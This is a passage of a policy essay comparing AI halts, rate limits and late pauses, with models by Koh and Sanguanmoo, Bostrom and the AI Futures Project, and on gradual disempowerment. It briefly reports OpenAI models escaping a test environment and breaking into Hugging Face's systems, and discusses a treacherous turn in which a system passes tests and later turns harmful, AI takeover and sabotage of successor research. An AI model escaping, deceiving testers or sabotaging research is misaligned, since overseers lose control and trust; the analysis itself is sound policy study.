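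Barak complains that no evidence about alignment gathered before the dangerous level would change the pessimists' minds, and he asked them what would. One replied that near-zero failure rates on current safety tests would help, as would a full understanding of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards, but admitted that even these results would probably not change their overall view. That partly supports Barak's complaint, but the difficulty affects both sides, because nobody can directly observe whether lessons carry over to the dangerous level before reaching it. In an older exchange with Christiano on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, Yudkowsky worried about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the critical stage.

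### A halt instead of a slower pace

If Yudkowsky is right, a slower approach to the decisive step gains little unless people use the time to find a much better theory of how AI systems work. A single careful company cannot gain that time by stopping. *AGI Ruin* estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. If the strongest developers hold back, they only postpone the danger unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops everywhere.

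Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), of MIRI, set out what such a halt would involve in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

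The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so developers could not train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Governments would locate and track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms produce stronger AI from the same computing power.

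The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian control. They also say that the political will does not yet exist, and they propose introducing the agreement in stages. Governments can correct a treaty after a bad start, but MIRI holds that people cannot do the same with superintelligence.

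They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That supports a halt only if nothing less drastic would reduce the risk nearly as well, which depends on whether people can divide the step. In the exchange titled *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher Will MacAskill said he knew nobody who believed both that the risk was 10 percent and that only a global moratorium could lower it. He favors trying many measures together and thinks the book's approach comes closer to staking humanity's future on one.

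People who expect lessons to carry over prioritize using each generation of AI well before building the next. Christiano wants aligned AI systems to advance alignment research and help demonstrate the dangers of unaligned ones convincingly. Marks thinks the value of this work depends on how much time people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar one generation is to the next. These views are compatible with slowing AI development, and in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown.

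The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Soares, whose response Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought it understated the danger. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if some engineers gave it a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapse and others gave it more than 90 percent. He also saw little use in the security measures the signers hope to develop, since he doubted they could contain a self-improving superintelligence. But the two camps can support some of the same preparations. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wants governments to have the option of either a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

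## The case for limiting the rate

Instead of halting a technology or letting companies develop it as fast as they can, a government can cap how far it advances in each period. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports in *AI Safety Newsletter 65* that more than 50,000 people signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and the public strongly supports it. Supporters of rate control want development to continue, but slowly enough for people to study each level of the technology and repair what goes wrong. Two economists have proved that a moving cap gives the best guarantee against an over-eager firm, and several groups have proposed different limits for AI.

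### A cap that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a firm that is scaling up a new technology. At the start nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad, and the further the firm scales it up, the more society gains or loses. The firm chooses a scale at each date and can never reduce it, so society has to live with the harm if the technology turns out to be bad. Both sides learn as the technology grows and as time passes, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator.

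The firm cares about the same outcomes as society but gives gains more weight relative to losses. This may be because other people bear part of the harm or because the firm takes an outsized share of the gains. In the model, if an outcome is worth *v* to society, it is worth *g*(*v*) to the firm, where *g* is an increasing convex function with *g*(0) = 0.

Suppose each unit of scale brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is good and a loss of 1 if it is bad, and the firm receives the whole gain but bears only half the loss. Scaling up is in society's interest if the chance that the technology is good is above one half, but it is in the firm's interest if the chance is above one third. If the chance is between one third and one half, the firm will scale up against society's interest.

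Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator use an adaptive speed limit rather than a tax, a fixed ceiling or a complicated schedule of payments. At each date the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it ran the project itself with only its own evidence. The firm can choose any level up to the cap without paying a fee. The cap rises when the evidence is good and stays where it is when the evidence is discouraging.

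### Why no rule has a better worst case

The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how skewed its interests are. The economists therefore judge each rule by how well society does, on average, against the worst firm the regulator could face. Their first theorem is that no rule does better on this measure than the adaptive speed limit.

The first half of the argument is that no rule can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't know, in which case no tax or payment could draw useful knowledge out of it.

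The second half shows that the speed limit never does worse than that. If the firm goes right up to the cap at every date, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short, it must have a reason, such as bad news the regulator hasn't seen or a wish to wait for more evidence. Because the firm is more eager than society to go ahead, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also a good enough reason for society to hold back.

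If the firm in the example privately learns that the chance of a good technology is only 25 percent, declining to add a unit of scale avoids an expected loss of 0.125 for the firm and 0.5 for society. Society's gain from the firm's restraint is always at least 1/*g*′(0) times the firm's own gain, where *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* just above zero. Much of the proof extends this comparison to firms that hold back now to keep their options open later.

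The speed limit also holds back a firm that has good private evidence that its technology is safe, because the regulator can't tell it from a reckless firm making the same claim. A regulator who had reason to trust the firm and cared more about the average result than the worst one might prefer a looser rule.

### Why the regulator would keep to it

A rule that seems sensible when a regulator announces it may seem like a mistake later. The firm may speed up or hold back to influence the next rule. The regulator may discover that the kind of firm it was guarding against does not exist, or it may lose the will to follow through once the technology has grown. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, at every point, no other rule for the rest of the path would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Their second theorem is that, when the technology can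 take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee.

Any rule with that guarantee must set the same cap and let the firm reach it at no net charge. Such rules can still differ in what they charge below the cap. For example, a regulator might charge the firm at low levels and refund the money when it reaches the cap. But the refund gives the firm a reason to continue even after bad news, so the regulator would later do better to remove it and leave the firm free to stop early. Once the regulator has removed every such incentive, only the plain cap is left. The plain cap therefore suits governments, which can rarely bind their successors, because it has no such incentive for a later regulator to remove.

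### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that slow progress is best. In the model, the regulator learns everything it can from a larger scale as soon as the firm reaches that scale. If waiting revealed nothing more, the best plan would be to do all the scaling on the first day and stop if the evidence turned bad. The case for going slowly therefore depends on evidence or remedies that take time to arrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo include remedies in an extension where work on a bad technology may turn it into a good one, though more slowly at larger scales. Both theorems still hold in this extension.

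The theorems also don't settle Yudkowsky's argument that we can learn too little about dangerous systems from weak ones. If results at small scales provide no information about large ones and the possible harm is great enough, an adaptive speed limit can amount to a halt, because the best cap stops below the dangerous level and stays there until better evidence emerges over time.

Other assumptions would be harder to meet in practice. The regulator faces a single firm, can see how far it has scaled the technology, and can reliably stop it from going further, so the model has no rivals abroad and no hidden projects. The firm must also be at least as eager as society to scale the technology, because a cap cannot speed up a firm that is too cautious. The economists do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

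### From a yearly limit to "pacing"

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for the leading AI developers to coordinate and gave two examples of how. Everyone could agree, with the backing of a new international body, to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", though they did not say what the rate should be. Alternatively, governments could set up one project for many of the existing efforts to join. They thought that trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky, because it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. OpenAI's other 2023 post, on AGI, suggested limiting the growth of the computing power that the most advanced developers use to create new models.

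By 2026 OpenAI was asking for conditions on AI development more than for limits on its rate. It wanted governments to agree on safety standards that would determine when development should slow or stop, and it said developers should put meeting those standards ahead of increasing capabilities when they cannot do both.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees of AI companies, asks the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, but not to use them yet. Its signers say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The signers propose no speed and name no date or event that should trigger a slowdown. In *More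 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that the signers he has talked to do not want a pause.

The letter came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signers, and both companies endorsed it. According to a count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. People signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while one of his colleagues signed but opposes stopping.

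This breadth causes confusion. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means", so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes unconditional from conditional pacing. Unconditional pacing applies the same restriction throughout, such as a rule that companies may never spend more than 10 percent of their computing power on AI research. Conditional pacing applies a restriction only when a test, such as a risk assessment or a capability threshold, triggers it. OpenAI's yearly limit was unconditional as stated. The cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend is conditional, so their theorems do not support a fixed yearly rate, which would let capability keep rising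 even after bad news.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes year by year what the group thinks governments should do. Its recommendation, Plan A, would have the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two countries would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down existing chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect. Companies would then train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.

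Plan A stops in the mid-2030s at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. Its planners think people could still contain such systems in guarded data centers even if the systems had bad aims, but they don't think this is true of superintelligence. Vast numbers of these expert-level systems then work on alignment. The plan is a rate limit followed by a long pause at a level chosen for its safety.

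Alexander gives four reasons not to go more slowly still:

- The treaty could collapse, as arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia have done.
- The planners expect inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project running on the rest could become dangerous in something over a decade.
- Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train a dangerous system on university equipment, which nobody could police.
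- Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent continue in the meantime.

All four are state risks, and the first three come from the slowdown itself or grow while it lasts. Alexander concludes that the countries should have a plan to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

Another danger is overhang, which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. The world's stock of AI chips grows during a slowdown, so if the deal failed, companies would start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Under Plan A, the countries would destroy the data centers built since the deal, so that a collapse would return them roughly to where they started.

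Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A, and he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be about 15 percent if they did. Even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year.

### Four options for the United States

A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a four-option plan that a single government could start on.

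| Option | What companies must do | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their strongest models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | They can stockpile training data for later |
| Compute minimums | Use at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | Most of the extra time comes at low capability, where it is worth least |
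| Nine-month lag | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
| Risk threshold | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month, as outside assessors estimate it | Companies will press the assessors for low estimates |

The group would start with the pause as a stopgap, move to either the compute minimums or the lag, and end with the risk threshold once competent assessors exist.

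Under the compute minimums, companies could use only 5 percent of their computing power to make models more capable. The group would require them to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to tell it from capability research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would pay for the work and share the results with its competitors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a formal model to compare taking the extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research.

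The nine-month lag matters most when progress is fast. If models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so people who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically have little reason to oppose the rule. Companies would probably release a model to the public before using it in their own research, which is the reverse of the order the group fears. The lag would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research on its successors.

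The risk threshold most resembles the adaptive speed limit, since it loosens when a company has good evidence of safety and tightens when it doesn't. It also rewards measures other than slowing down, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaves or choosing a safer but less efficient design.

The AI Futures Project derives its 1 percent figure from an example. In it, assessors think that a full-speed takeoff, from AI that fully automates coding to AI better than top experts at nearly everything, would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent risk of AI takeover. They think regulation could lower the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, that risk averages roughly 1 percent a month each. The group would set the maximum somewhat higher because the later months are likely to be more dangerous.

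But a monthly threshold does not limit the total risk. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined 40 percent after 17 months, and nearly 60 percent after 30. Regulators would also need to track the total. The group acknowledges that 1 percent is very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

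By November 2026 the group had proposed a simpler first step. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) ask companies to disclose regularly how they use their computing power, subject to independent audit, and then to shift some of it away from capability research. In their illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration they expect once AI does most AI research, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to set up either Plan A or MIRI's international halt, which they call Plan S.

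The cap applies to research as well as to training new models. Lifland argues that if governments only delay training runs, researchers will keep finding better algorithms, and companies will use them all at once when the runs are approved. He calls this a software overhang. The limit on training compute that OpenAI suggested in 2023 would have this problem unless it also slowed research.

The group's calls for pacing have become more urgent. In August its members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately, though they all wanted a moderate trial. In November Lifland wrote that companies should begin pacing as soon as possible.

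### Slowdown or pause

Leicht calls a pause a blunder because developers would stop and later resume in a worse position, whereas pacing lets people choose the speed. Supporters of a slowdown add that alignment researchers may need stronger AI systems to make progress, and that nobody knows when to start a pause or when it would be safe to end it. One proposal would stretch the progress of 2025 over five to ten years. It would start as soon as possible and last until developers build superintelligence, so nobody would have to choose the right moment.

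People who prefer a pause reply that these arguments apply equally to a pause and a rate limit. They argue that the theory of alignment has received little effort, so researchers may be able to make progress without stronger systems, and if they can't, governments can end the pause and proceed slowly. They also argue that judging when further scaling is safe and how fast to proceed is no easier than judging when to end a pause, and that a pause is simpler to write into law and enforce.

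This reply is mostly right, but its weakest point is the assumption that the only evidence people gain by continuing to scale is that they have survived so far. Christiano and Barak expect them to learn much more, and if they are right, a slowdown provides lessons that a pause cannot. If Yudkowsky is right, those extra lessons are worth little and the simpler policy, a pause, is better. The theorems don't settle the choice, because a pause is a speed limit whose cap stays fixed for a while. A regulator who followed the rule would keep the cap fixed when only time could provide useful evidence, and raise it when larger scale could provide it.

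Both sides also have to judge how dangerous current systems are. In a paper revised in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo called the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because people had since learned a great deal from stronger systems without significant harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

The length of a halt matters too. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one of its authors conceded that Plan S might be better than Plan A. The main argument against Plan S is that the agreement will eventually fail and the race will resume. A contributor to the scenario preferred a third plan that would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of chips, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Others objected that limits on chips won't help if someone publishes an algorithm efficient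 enough to run on modest hardware. Kokotajlo answered that stricter controls on publishing research would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

A middle proposal alternates advances with halts. Governments would stop progress until experts broadly agreed that they understood the strongest existing systems, and ideally also knew how society should adapt to them. Governments would then allow another advance and stop again. Supporters of this proposal object to a steady slow rate because capability would rise whether or not understanding kept up. They compare today's developers to engineers who keep planes in the air with a collection of tricks but have no theory of why planes fly.

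Kokotajlo expects something similar for practical reasons. In the interview Rodriguez and Cox published, he said developers will probably have to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. He doubted that a few months would be enough. Plan A also allows its mid-2030s pause to continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

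Under the alternating plan, someone has to decide before every advance whether experts understand a system well enough. The 2025 letter sets a similar test only once, for superintelligence. If the experts never agreed during one of the plan's halts, that halt would be permanent.

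## The case for moving fast and pausing before full deployment

Bostrom (2026) argues for a single pause near the end, rather than the many halts on the way to superintelligence that the alternating plan needs. Developers would move quickly until they can build AGI, then hold it back for a while before releasing it at scale, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would pause at that point because he expects researchers to learn far more about safety in the first months after the system exists than in the same number of months before.

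### Before and after the system exists

In Bostrom's model, Phase 1 runs from now until developers could first deploy AGI. Phase 2 is any deliberate delay between that point and full launch. He thinks technical difficulty and competition largely determine how long Phase 1 lasts, while company leaders or governments may have a real choice about Phase 2.

During Phase 1, safety researchers can study weaker systems and devise methods that seem likely to carry over to AGI, but they don't yet know which design will produce it. Once they have the system, they can run it in confined settings, raise its capabilities slowly while they look for failures, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It fades as researchers solve the easier problems, so he divides Phase 2 into four parts.

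| Phase | Length | Share of the remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% |

Phase 2a is so short that it removes only about 30 percent of the risk, and Phase 2b removes a quarter of what is left. Together they take 1.3 years and cut the risk almost in half. At the slower Phase 1 rate, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

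### How long to wait

Bostrom compares launch times by a person-affecting standard, which counts only how long and how well people alive today can expect to live. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without AGI and 1,400 with it, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that a year of life counts 3 percent less for each year it lies in the future. He also assumes that extra years add less value the longer a life already is.

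The next table gives the best length of pause once the system exists, for a few cases from Bostrom's results. The starting risk is the chance that launching AGI today would cause a catastrophe, and safety work in Phases 1 and 2c removes 5 percent of the risk per year.

| Length of Phase 1 | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
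| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

The same few pause lengths recur because Phases 2a, 2b and 2c end at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and in many of these cases the best plan is to wait until safety progress slows and then launch. The lengths therefore come largely from the timetable Bostrom assumed.

He then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a five-year Phase 1, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 entirely, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. That launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it would with no speeding up and no pause. Taking all five years of Phase 1 and then pausing would lower the risk at launch to about 20 percent. But an extra year of Phase 1 would raise the chance of a safe launch by less than 2 percent, and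 one person in 40 would die in that year. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the best plan uses all five years of Phase 1 and then pauses for 2.2 years.

### Why testing replaces the date

In a further model by Bostrom, the decision-maker no longer knows the starting risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the true risk on the same timetable as before. Developers test the system each time this work cuts the risk by another 20 percent, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

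Suppose the system already exists, so there is no Phase 1. The first test comes after a little over two months, when the average of the seven possible risk levels has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. Bayes' rule gives more weight to the risk levels that made the test result likely. If the system passes, the estimated risk falls to 24 percent, and if it fails, the estimate rises to 64 percent. A pass lowers the estimate by more than the next year of safety work would.

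A developer who fixed the launch date in advance would launch on the same day whatever the results, so the best plan is a rule that gives a decision for each possible run of results. In the case without a Phase 1, a developer following this rule waits an average of 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years if it is 50 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait compared with the best fixed pause. In the case above, where safety work in Phase 2c removes 5 percent of the risk per year, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If safety work removes 10 percent per year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. In both cases testing improves the expected result by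 Bostrom's standard, though only by 3 or 4 percent.

The gains are small partly because the tests are crude. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent, so a pass barely distinguishes them. Tests also become less frequent as safety work slows. With no Phase 1 and the slower Phase 2c, the second test comes after about seven months, the third after 20 months and the fourth after six years.

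### What the plan takes for granted

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his numbers. His rates of safety progress are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. He also assumes the windfall is the same size however fast developers finish Phase 1. But researchers would develop many of their Phase 2a methods during Phase 1, so rushing could leave them with a finished system and few good ways to study it.

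The plan also works only if people can study the system safely before they deploy it. In the model, AI causes a catastrophe only at launch, and a failed test harms nobody. Yudkowsky would object that a system strong enough to be worth studying may be too dangerous to run. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows that a system can do damage outside the laboratory before its developer releases it.

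The tests work only if a dangerous system fails them about as often as it would cause a catastrophe after launch. If every dangerous system behaved safely during testing and turned harmful later, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they would all pass, and the best rule would again be a fixed pause.

Bostrom considers that the world may become more dangerous during the pause. Systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, or could provoke a major war. If the death rate doubled when Phase 2 began, the best pause for a 20 percent starting risk and no Phase 1 would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. This calculation covers the state risk to people's lives from the surrounding world, but not the chance that the system itself escapes while researchers study it.

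### Objections to the timing

Jack Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, suggests in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, since reaching for it at the wrong moment causes injury. A reader of the paper called it the "Tokyo Drift strategy", after a film about street racing, because it is like accelerating toward a cliff and turning at the last second.

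The best reply is that a developer doesn't have to guess the moment in advance, because the pause starts when the system exists and test results determine how long it lasts. But this requires a recognizable starting point, and Bostrom accepts that AGI may arrive through a series of small advances. Each new system would then bring a small windfall, and the same reasoning would favor a short pause after each one. His plan would then resemble the alternating plan.

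Another commenter argued that following the model could postpone the launch forever. If the recommended wait is three years today, the people alive next year could run the model again and get the same answer. The argument is mistaken as long as safety work continues, because next year's risk is lower and the recommended wait is shorter. Bostrom describes a more realistic version in a footnote. The people with power over the launch may always be fairly young and healthy, so each group has good reason to wait another few decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about it happening under a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion.

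### Objections to the standard

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, consent, and most of what people want besides a long and pleasant life. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence. Bostrom states that the paper covers only one perspective, and Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it. A forum post, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, adds that the paper ignores outcomes worse than extinction.

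In the comments on his paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standard as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies, whoever makes the final decision.

That is a fair defense of the exercise, but the recommended pause depends heavily on the standard used. One commenter rebuilt the paper's simplest model and assumed people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. Every best launch date in that part of the paper moved back by at least four years.

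The multiphase model's results change even more if only survival of the species counts. With no Phase 1, a starting risk of 50 percent and the slower Phase 2c, Binder's rule lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the background hazard is 1 percent a year, and to about 78 years if it is 0.1 percent. Hurrying through Phase 1 would then be a mistake, because a year of Phase 1 removes 5 percent of the remaining risk and a year of Phase 2d removes only 2 percent.

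Other readers asked why Bostrom never estimates the chance that medicine will extend lives without AGI. He shows that this would affect the best length for a pause, which would be 6.3 years in the same case if the death rate fell to its post-AGI level as soon as Phase 2 began. He replied that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far. He added that AI short of AGI might speed it up, and he sees this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

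### Badly run pauses

Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Regulators may impose paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real dangers. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, where it would get less outside scrutiny. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban.

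A defender of pauses answered that much of the list describes failed pauses. A successful pause would also stop work on hardware and algorithms, and would end when the world agreed it should. This is true, but governments deciding whether to attempt a pause have to consider how likely it is to fail and what happens if it does.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead by pausing. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he expects leads of only a few months, and the AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, gives the leading country four to eight months. A developer with such a lead might get through Phase 2a but not Phase 2b. If American and Chinese developers were level, Bostrom thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking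 that the biggest data centers were idle.

The pressure to launch would also be greatest during the pause. The forum post predicts that promising medical results from AI will start a public debate about rushing to superintelligence, and notes that Western politicians tend to be old. Bostrom's standard implies that old people have the most to gain from an early launch.

### A late pause and a limited rate

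Bostrom's testing rule resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, since both allow an advance after good evidence and delay it after bad evidence. He also agrees with the AI Futures Project that time is less valuable at low capability than near the top, which the group considers the weakness of its own compute minimums.

A speed limit and Bostrom's proposal differ over Phase 1. Under a speed limit, a regulator would restrain developers at any capability level where the evidence was discouraging, including years before AGI. Bostrom would often have developers speed up during those years. His advice makes sense if weaker systems do little harm and researchers can learn little from them that they couldn't learn faster from the finished system. But as Gan points out, if training and running weaker systems is dangerous, a late pause doesn't protect against those earlier hazards.

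Moving fast also leaves less time to prepare for the pause. Governments would need ways to inspect data centers, and developers would need tests that a deceptive system can't easily pass. People would have to build both during Phase 1, which the plan tries to shorten.

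## The case that gradual change is dangerous in itself

Bostrom's model leaves out any harm that AI does in the years before launch. Other writers expect much of the harm to come in those years, through changes too small to count as disasters. They describe several processes, some of which get worse when a transition takes longer and others when people divide it into more steps. One would probably happen at almost any pace short of a sudden takeover.

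### Influence lost without a single bad step

Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that this could cost people control of the future even if no AI system attacked anyone. A political campaign can try thousands of ways to persuade a voter and keep whatever works. Trial and error can't help the voter judge which candidate would make the country better, because nobody can score the answer. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may end up suppressing them.

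Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and to replace each bad measure with a better one. Eventually this becomes too complicated to do without AI, and the AI that helps is also pursuing something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Incomes really will be rising, and any country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily.

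In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues say they think economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, strikes and consumer choice, but more because these systems have never been able to function without human work and judgment. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would end that dependence.

In the economy, wages let people buy things, and their purchases largely determine what companies make. When the paper appeared, consumer spending was about 70 percent of US output, and workers' pay had been about 60 percent for over a century. If AI does the work, both shares shrink. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them easier to replace.

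An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea can survive without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an erratic personality called Sydney and users posted their conversations with it online. The posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

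Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect, and automated police would not join an uprising.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. If a government replaces lost wages with payments funded by a tax on AI, people can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Regulating what AI may publish to protect culture gives the government power over what its citizens believe. Giving voters more control over the government helps less if AI shapes what the voters want. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying.

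In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a coauthor of the paper, compared the process to the decline of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. English kings kept the throne but lost nearly all their power.

Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that people will still own capital after they stop earning wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn something, governments can tax it. He therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few owners and officials. If developers had solved alignment, those few would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. He guesses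 that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson's reply is convincing about a small minority, but most people would still lose their influence. He also thinks people can leave much of the problem for later, because a gradual process gives them time to understand it and respond. Kulveit and colleagues think people may no longer have the power to respond by then, because votes, strikes and taxes would lose their force.

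### Damage that adds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk, the subject of most discussion of existential risk from AI, is the risk of a single abrupt catastrophe. Under accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

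Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into networked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have survived the same attack.

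Whether damage adds up depends on how fast society repairs it. Suppose ten shocks each remove 10 of society's 100 points of resilience. If they arrive together, or if nothing heals between them, society loses all 100 points. If half the accumulated damage heals before each new shock, the loss never exceeds 20 points. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on repair being slow or slowing as damage grows, and she expects society to become less able to correct itself.

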